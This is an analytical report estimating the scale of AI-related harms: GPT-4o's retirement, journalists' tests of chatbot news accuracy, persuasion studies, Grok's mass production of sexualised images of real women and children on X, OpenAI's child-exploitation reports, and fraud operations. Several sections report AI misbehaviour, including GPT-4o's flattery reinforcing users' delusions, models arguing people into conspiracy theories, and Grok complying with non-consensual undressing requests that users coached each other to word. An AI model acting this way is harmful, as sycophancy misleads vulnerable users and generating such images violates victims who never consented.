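GPT-4o's retirement gave a rough idea of how many people relied on one model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February, saying that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing it each day.

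How many people this share represents depends on the total number of users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated 100,000 from an estimated 100 million daily users. That user estimate is too low, because OpenAI had announced 800 million weekly users the previous October. Each of them used ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so the daily average was at least 114 million.

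| Assumption | Total users | 0.1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate of daily users | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Weekly users each come on one day a week | 114 million a day | 114,000 |
| Weekly users come on three days a week on average | 343 million a day | 343,000 |
| OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users | 800 million | 800,000 |

These are mostly daily figures. If 343,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, up to 2.4 million different people could have chosen it over a week.

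The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. Only paying customers could, and OpenAI had about 50 million individual subscribers in February 2026. If 343,000 of them used GPT-4o on a given day, that is about 0.7% of subscribers, seven times the published share. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Some people who preferred GPT-4o for such conversations may have stopped using it for that reason.

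Choosing GPT-4o does not prove emotional dependence, however. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. One creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business. In Wu's larger collection, which runs to March 2026, 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. That share is similar to the 0.1% who chose GPT-4o, but nothing shows that they were the same people.

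The protesters were few. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's 61,846 posts came from 6,270, an average of almost ten each. Even if all 6,270 were daily users of GPT-4o, they would be at most about 5% of the lowest plausible total. Their posts are good evidence of why some people cared so much, but not of how the rest felt.

The 0.1% figure is reasonable for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to keep running an old model, but it is less useful for judging harm, which depends on how many people were affected and how badly. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, while others would be fine. Keeping the model also had risks if it was more likely than its successor to reinforce a user's delusion.

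The retirement could have helped measure those risks. Everyone who still used GPT-4o lost it on the same day, whether or not they were ready to stop. OpenAI could compare how these users' well-being changed after 13 February with how it changed among similar subscribers who had already moved to newer models. People who had stayed with GPT-4o may have differed from the rest in many ways, but differences that already existed in January would not explain a sudden change in mid-February.

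## Wrong answers: the European broadcasters' test of news questions

Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found significant problems in 45% of the answers AI assistants gave them to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected the answers in May and June 2025 and published the results that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

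The EBU does not seem to have repeated the test. It was still citing the 45% figure at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Most of the problems behind that figure concerned sources. Serious errors of fact or quotation appeared in 20% of answers, which is the better starting point for estimating misinformation.

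### How the journalists judged the answers

The broadcasters put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an assistant that specialises in searching the web. They chose the questions from audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added questions about local stories. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the extra ones, without knowing which assistant had written each answer. The main results cover only the shared questions.

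The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts and any direct quotes were right.
- **Sourcing:** whether the sources that the assistant cited supported its claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the reader could tell one from the other.
- **Editorialising:** whether the assistant added a point of view that its source had not expressed.
- **Context:** whether a non-expert would get a complete enough picture.

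For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An entirely true answer could still count towards the 45%, for instance because its link led to the wrong page.

Some errors were easy to spot. Three of the assistants told broadcasters that Francis was still Pope weeks after he had died, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other errors were harder to spot. Gemini said that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006.

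### Differences between the assistants

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts, excluding quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest serious factual errors. Without it, the overall rate would have been 34%. Gemini also misquoted people more often than the others, so when misquotations are counted as inaccuracies, all four assistants had serious errors in 18% to 22% of answers. On this evidence, switching assistants in 2025 would have done little to protect someone from misinformation, though it would have made the answers easier to check.

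### What could have pushed the results up or down

The results depend heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Someone who mostly asks about sport may therefore get a much lower share of bad answers than the test average.

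The broadcasters did not choose questions to make the assistants fail. They had to set the list well in advance, so it included few questions about breaking news, which assistants handle badly. The results were therefore probably better than someone following the news as it happens would get.

Two other choices made the test less like ordinary use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few people would ask for this, and it may have led assistants to credit broadcasters with things they had not reported. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep assistants off their websites. With the blocks in place, the assistants would have had to rely more on other sources.

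The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because assistants compete with them for audiences and use their reporting. When it announced the study, the EBU (2025) said that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on the integrity of information. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer, but journalists could still have been strict with all four. If a quarter of the answers they marked as seriously inaccurate had only minor errors, the rate would fall from 20% to 15%. Project teams checked every significant problem for evidence, which should have removed some exaggeration but would not have found errors that the journalists missed.

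The journalists didn't rate any human-written articles or search results for comparison, so the study shows how often assistants fell short of professional standards, but not whether people would have been better informed without them.

### Whether accuracy has improved

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and in its own results the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with serious inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance, because the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237. The comparison may also understate how much the technology improved, because the BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second.

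NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found the opposite trend. Chatbots repeated false information in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The EBU report cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time in 2024 but always answered in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the share with false information rose from about 26% to 35%, so the drop in refusals accounts for roughly half of the overall increase.

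All these tests used models that are now old. The free version of ChatGPT in the broadcasters' test ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the best newer evidence, an experiment in July 2026. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

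The chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%), according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The remaining chatbot answers were muddled. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph.

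The comparison was lenient towards search engines. A results page passed if just one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, even if several links above it did. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, so the 15% may not reflect what Google users would find. Fifteen stories are also too few for a precise estimate, and Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. Still, NPR also took part in the broadcasters' test and had no obvious reason to favour chatbots, which makes its result more convincing.

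The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most of the questions where they appeared. More people see these summaries than ask a chatbot about the news, so the summaries could mislead more people even if they were as accurate as chatbot answers.

### How many people get news from chatbots

About 10% of people in the countries covered by the Reuters Institute's annual survey use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call it their main source. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that use is highest among the youngest adults, at 17%, and among people who follow the news closely. Many chatbot news users will therefore see the same stories elsewhere and could notice a mistake.

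National figures vary with the question. The survey puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain, according to Press Gazette. But Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that 21% of adults had used an AI app or service for news in the past month (张, 2026, *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*). The longer period can't explain the whole gap, because even if a different 4% of adults used chatbots for news each week, the monthly total would be only about 17%. Ofcom's wording may also have led people to include AI features in other products.

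Counts of all users are a poor substitute for these surveys. Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users don't ask about the news in a given week, and many of the problems the journalists found would not have misled anyone. Multiplying 1.2 billion by the broadcasters' 45%, which gives 540 million people, would therefore overstate the number misled.

### From a wrong answer to a false belief

Estimating how many people chatbots mislead about the news requires knowing how many people ask, how many questions they ask, how often the answers could mislead them, how often they believe those answers, and how often the false belief matters. The table works through these steps for a million adults under three sets of assumptions.

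| Step | Low | Middle | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use a chatbot for news in a week | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Reuters Institute survey |
| News questions each person asks | 1 | 3 | 10 | guess |
| Answers that could materially mislead | 10% | 20% | 25% | broadcasters' tests; the low figure assumes that newer models make half as many errors |
| Misleading answers that people believe | 25% | 50% | 75% | guess, informed by surveys about trust |
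| False beliefs that affect something important | 1% | 10% | 20% | guess |
| **Important false beliefs in a week** | **25** | **3,000** | **37,500** | |

The highest result is 1,500 times the lowest. The error rate, which 271 journalists measured, accounts for a factor of only 2.5. The number of questions and the share of beliefs that matter are both guesses, and they account for factors of 10 and 20. A study of what people ask chatbots and what they do with the answers would therefore narrow the range much more than another test of accuracy.

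Surveys provide some indirect evidence about belief. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports 72% from another survey, but that survey covers only people who use AI for news, who presumably trust it more than other chatbot users do. Neither survey measures how many people believe a particular wrong answer, and someone may trust a chatbot in general and still know that Pope Francis has died.

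People can also check a chatbot's answer against its source. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That suggests a little under half of these users check often, although people may overstate how often they check. Bad sourcing makes checking less useful, because a reader who follows a link to a page that doesn't mention the claim can't tell whether the claim is false or the link is wrong.

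Whether a false belief matters depends on what the person does next. Getting the number of World Cup hosts wrong may do little harm, but a shopkeeper who thinks the law bans only buying vapes could break it by selling them. An error can also matter more when many people receive it at once, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

The table also includes false beliefs that people would have formed without chatbots. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use search engines less, and news sites less too, though by a smaller margin. Search is therefore probably the most common alternative. If search would have misled people 15% of the time, compared with 20% for chatbots, then chatbots would be adding 750 false beliefs in the middle column. If search would have misled them 25% of the time, chatbots would be preventing 750. Chatbots did better in NPR's test on propaganda,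 but no test described here has compared them with search on ordinary news questions.

### Why users' error rate differs from the model's

Tests like the broadcasters' use clearly written questions and judge the chatbot's answers. A randomised trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and how urgently to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

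| | Models on their own | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than those who used other sources. If we had estimated the harm from the models' own scores, we would have expected about 5 in 100 people to miss the condition, but more than 65 in 100 did.

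The conversations help explain the gap. People often left out important symptoms, and the models didn't always ask about them. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, it might also mention wrong ones, and the user had to choose between them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

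The trial used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. But knowing more medicine would not have helped much with naming the condition, because the models already scored almost 95% on their own. The participants were also acting out written scenarios. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a written paragraph can convey, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

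Users may sometimes do better than the model on news, since they can recognise an outdated answer or ask a follow-up question. Asking follow-up questions is the most common way people use chatbots for news. Users may also do worse, for instance by asking a question that assumes a false story is true. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to follow the news with a chatbot, a search engine or a broadcaster's website, and then testing what they know.

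### When chatbots correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also leave people better informed. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by answering the evidence they had given, while a comparison group talked to the model about an unrelated subject.

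Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. Someone who began at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 would drop to 64. The result is impressive because such beliefs are hard to change, but most participants still believed their theory to some extent.

Ordinary chatbot use may not have the same effect, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue against each theory. Without that instruction, a chatbot may go along with the user, as GPT-4o often did in the audit of delusional conversations. A later study involving some of the same researchers, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), found that a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory could raise belief about as much as one told to argue against it could lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less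 able to promote the theories.

Chatbots also rely on human fact-checking. Abu-Fadel describes research in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Chatbots could give worse answers if they draw readers and income away from fact-checking organisations.

### Political questions

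Politics seems to make up a small part of chatbot use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, from 2023 to 2025, and found political content in 3.9% of them. Its definition of political content was broad and included practical matters such as help with a complaint to a government agency. People asked for information, drafted text or worked through documents far more often than they gave an opinion.

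The 3.9% can't be applied directly to ChatGPT's users. One collection came from people who agreed to publish their chats in return for access to the model, another from a site for comparing models, and the third from conversations that users chose to share. Someone with a private political worry is unlikely to appear in any of them.

Zu also compared American conversations just before and after the Associated Press declared Trump the winner of the 2024 election. The amount of political use hardly changed, but users expressed more opinions, and more extreme ones. There was no similar shift in other countries. A rate of harm measured in a quiet month might therefore be too low for the days around an election, when false answers could also do more damage.

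Political questions are probably among the ones chatbots answer worst. In the broadcasters' test, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem other than sourcing. The language of the question also matters. NPR cites research that found models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and found similar patterns for other countries with little press freedom. NPR's own test was only in English, so its 7% failure rate may be too low for people who ask in other languages.

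There is still no good estimate of what share of chatbots' political answers are wrong in real use, because Zu classified users' messages but not the chatbots' replies. Fact-checkers could estimate that share by rating a sample of replies from the roughly 168,000 political conversations in the three collections.

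## Sexualised images made with Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

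Grok has a public account on X. Anyone could mention it in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for changes, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. The editing feature launched on 29 December, according to Newswav. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that interest then surged.

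One woman wrote, "I didn't give you my permission," about a sexualised image of herself. Victims' friends, relatives and employers could see these images, and deleting a post doesn't remove the copies others have saved.

### How many images there were

CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the images Grok had posted and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures.

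| | Images in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised and likely to show a child | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

Each image in the sample stands for about 231 of the 4.6 million that Grok posted. The sampling error on the total of 3 million is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it comes from 101 images. Mistakes about age could matter as much as sampling error. If 20 of the 101 images showed adults who looked young, the estimate would fall to about 18,700.

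Later writers have dropped this uncertainty. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although that figure is the middle of a range. Some of the images may also fall outside the legal definition of abuse material, because CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly, to include anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

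That definition depends only on the finished picture, so it would include both a picture a man requested of himself in swimming trunks and one a stranger made by having Grok undress a woman. The 3 million figure is therefore not an estimate of non-consensual images, though many of the images were clearly non-consensual.

The New York Times counted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, well below CCDH's total. It used two AI models to find the images and checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, measured how many images showed people in minimal clothing.

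| | Images examined | Dates of the images | Share sexualised or in minimal clothing | Share showing women in this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | about 43% |
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | not estimated | at least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | about 43% |

The three studies nearly agree about women. CCDH's figure in the last column comes from Newswav, which reported that almost 2 million of CCDH's 3 million images showed women. So CCDH's total is higher than the newspaper's 1.8 million mainly because the newspaper left out men and children. The agreement also makes it less likely that CCDH exaggerated, a reasonable worry because Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

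The number of images of children is less certain. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing among those that appeared to show people aged 18 or under. If the same share held for all 4.6 million images, the total would be about 7,000, less than a third of CCDH's estimate. But most of Bouchaud's images predate the peak, and an AI model first selected the images by age and may have missed some.

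Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator, whereas CCDH's total averages 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative. It counted only the images it could observe on the day the surge began, and tried to exclude consensual ones.

All these studies cover only pictures that Grok posted publicly on X, so they miss any that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, said people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

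### Victims who never used Grok

Most of the people in the pictures had not asked for them. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok came from someone who had not written the original post. Many of those requests were ordinary questions, so this is not the share of images made without consent. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes a smaller study of the requests themselves. A doctoral researcher in Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

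A victim didn't need to use Grok or X, since anyone with a copy of a photograph could post it. Indicator reports that Grok produced a sexualised picture of a woman who had just been killed in Minneapolis. Only about 6% of the images in Bouchaud's collection showed recognisable public figures, so most people were at risk for reasons other than fame. The population at risk is closer to everyone who has appeared in a photograph that someone else can get.

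The number of people who made the images was probably much smaller than the number of images. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, or 2.4 each, and the true average was probably higher because the collection missed some of their images. At 2.4 each, about 2 million users would account for all 4.6 million images. That is less than 2% of the roughly 117 million monthly users SpaceX reported for Grok's AI features in March 2026.

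Nobody has counted the victims. If every sexualised image showed a different person, there would be 3 million. Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. The same ratio would give about 265,000 people for Grok. The forum's members may have chosen the same celebrities repeatedly more often than Grok's users did, in which case the number of victims would be higher. Multiplying Grok's user count by a rate of harm among its users would miss nearly all the victims.

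### Why so many people joined in

Software for making fake sexual images existed long before Grok, but users had to find a specialist site or learn to run a program, and then find somewhere to share the result. On X, the photographs, the tool and the audience were in one place. A person could type a short request under a photo and get a picture back without knowing anything about image editing.

Each public result could also lead to more requests, because thousands of people might see that one had worked and try it themselves. Nobody else would have learned how from a private image in a standalone app. The Guardian reports that users coached one another on how to word their requests.

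The timing suggests that this attention mattered as much as the feature. Conger and colleagues report more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. CCDH's count starts two days earlier than theirs, and subtracting their total from it leaves at most about 110,000 images a day for 29 and 30 December, compared with an average of nearly 500,000 a day from 31 December. The feature may have reached some users late, so Musk's post may not explain the whole increase. But the number of people with access to Grok can't have grown fourteenfold over the New Year holiday.

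### xAI's restrictions

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Charging for a tool puts off people who were only joining in because everyone else was, though it doesn't make the images less harmful. It also gives X payment details for those who continue.

X went further on 14 January and blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that requests for bikinis mostly stopped working after that, though Grok still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. When they reported this on 22 January, the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

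X also warned, in a statement quoted by TechSpot, that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This might deter some people, but X would have to identify offenders among perhaps 2 million users after the images were public. Blocking the request protects the victim by preventing the image from being made.

### Ofcom's investigation

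Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The case was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then, Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

Ofcom had also been examining whether children could see pornography on X. It found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach material that should have been off limits, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It has made no finding on X's duties in this area and could return to them.

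If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It could then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Britain's data protection regulator has opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

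Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. If two people made the same picture with the same model, one on X and one in a separate app, Ofcom might be able to act only on the one made on X.

### The European Commission's investigation and the new ban

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties already applied to X because of its size. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether X submitted the risk assessment that the law requires before such a change.

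heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission did not impose emergency measures, because X had repeatedly tried to fix the problem. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that fine concerned deceptive design, advertising and researchers' access to data, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The Grok case still had no outcome in early December 2026.

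Vergnolle's study of X's documents suggests why the law didn't prevent the episode. X had published three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X had enough users to fall under the strictest rules, but those rules rely on the company to decide what to assess. Outside researchers could check those decisions, but Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into AI-generated sexual images on the network.

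A newer European rule applies regardless of the number of users. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

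The ban is narrower than the definitions researchers used to count Grok's images. A picture that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini counts towards CCDH's 3 million but may not show "intimate parts" in the legal sense. Enforcement has also barely started. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular sites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect.

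### Size against safeguards

The largest known wave of sexualised images came from Grok, even though ChatGPT had far more users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, almost eight times Grok's monthly users in March. This suggests that misuse does not depend mainly on the number of users.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because there is no similar count for ChatGPT, whose images are private unless someone shares them. Researchers could count Grok's images only because Grok posted them publicly. The changes in Grok's own output are better evidence. The number of images it produced multiplied within days, while its number of potential users stayed much the same. Output fell again when X restricted the feature.

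An assistant with weak safeguards can produce more abusive images than one with many more users. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of each of two assistants tries to make one abusive image. If the first assistant has 900 million users and blocks 99% of attempts, it produces 900 images. If the second has 100 million users and blocks 10%, it produces 9,000.

| | Larger assistant | Smaller assistant |
|---|---|---|
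| Users | 900 million | 100 million |
| Attempts | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Images that get through | 900 | 9,000 |

The smaller assistant produces ten times as many abusive images as the larger one. The gap could be wider in practice, because people who see an assistant block such requests may not bother trying, and when requests succeed publicly, people make more of them.

Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from The Washington Post. A larger team would not have guaranteed better decisions, and someone still chose to release the feature. But X was evidently able to block sexualised edits of real people, since it did much of this within about two weeks of the surge.

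### OpenAI's reports to the child-protection clearinghouse

A count of misuse can grow much faster than the number of users without an equal rise in abuse, as OpenAI's reports of suspected child exploitation show. American law requires companies to report apparent child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports on to the police. OpenAI sent about 79 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the first half of 2024.

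| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 947 | 75,027 | 126,597 |
| Pieces of content | 3,252 | 74,559 | 126,226 |
| Pieces of content per report | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The 2024 figures come from the WIRED article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), and the latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

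Part of the jump came from how OpenAI grouped content into reports. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and only one in 2025, so although the number of reports rose 79-fold, the amount of content rose about 23-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled over the same period, so reported content per user rose nearly sixfold.

OpenAI attributes the increase to more users, more products that accept images, and an investment in late 2024 in its capacity to review and report material. The investment increased detection. New ways to upload images could have increased both abuse and detection, because they gave people more opportunities to submit illegal files and OpenAI more files to check. The published figures don't show how much of the increase came from each.

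Other evidence suggests that detection explains much of the jump. The Internet Watch Foundation recorded more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated child abuse content in the first half of 2025, up 14% on the year before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. The foundation looks for different material in different places, so its trend need not match OpenAI's, but a 23-fold increase in actual abuse would probably have raised its count by more than 14%.

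OpenAI's reports also stopped growing faster than its user count after 2025. They rose by 69% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 125% between February 2025 and February 2026, and by about 40% between the end of July 2025 and the end of July 2026, so reports and users grew at broadly similar rates. A one-off improvement in detection would produce this pattern, a jump followed by steadier growth.

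None of the figures measures the number of offenders or victims. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or file, and extra reports when it learns more about a serious case. It reports both uploads and requests, so a report can concern someone who uploaded an existing image, or a request that ChatGPT refused. The number of reports also depends on how thoroughly a company checks for such uploads and requests.

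NCMEC's national total needs even more care. In 2025 it received more than 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of them, and those contained no information that anyone could act on. Among the rest were:

- more than 145,000 about people using AI tools to alter abuse files;
- more than 30,000 about people trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and written requests;
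- more than 12,000 about abuse material in the data used to train AI models;
- more than 7,000 about people who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material;
- more than 133,000 that didn't contain enough information to show how AI was involved.

Changes in the law can also increase the number of reports. Online platforms reported 8,480 cases of suspected child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to a 2024 law that required such reports, and believes the new total more realistically reflects trafficking that was already happening.

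OpenAI's figures would be more useful if it published how many different accounts it reported, how many files it checked, and when it changed its detection methods. A count of confirmed new images made with its models would be even more useful, because in those cases the assistant itself produced the abuse.

### Fraud and influence operations

Fraud and political influence operations depend even less on how many people use an assistant. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about the operations they catch, which typically involve an organised group with a small cluster of accounts. The group chooses its targets, and its reach depends on its money, its mailing lists and its skill at avoiding detection.

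Suppose a gang uses 20 accounts on an AI assistant to write messages to 500,000 people. If the assistant gains another 100 million ordinary users, the rate of misuse per user falls, but the gang still targets 500,000 people. If the gang targets a million people from the same 20 accounts, the number of targets doubles but the rate stays the same.

Grok's images came from the opposite kind of misuse, in which a very large number of people each did a little. A simple block can stop most of these people, because few casual users will work hard to get around it. A professional gang has more reason to open new accounts, disguise its requests or switch to a model it can run on its own computers. Banning its 20 accounts might then remove it from one company's threat reports without protecting any of the 500,000 people on its list.
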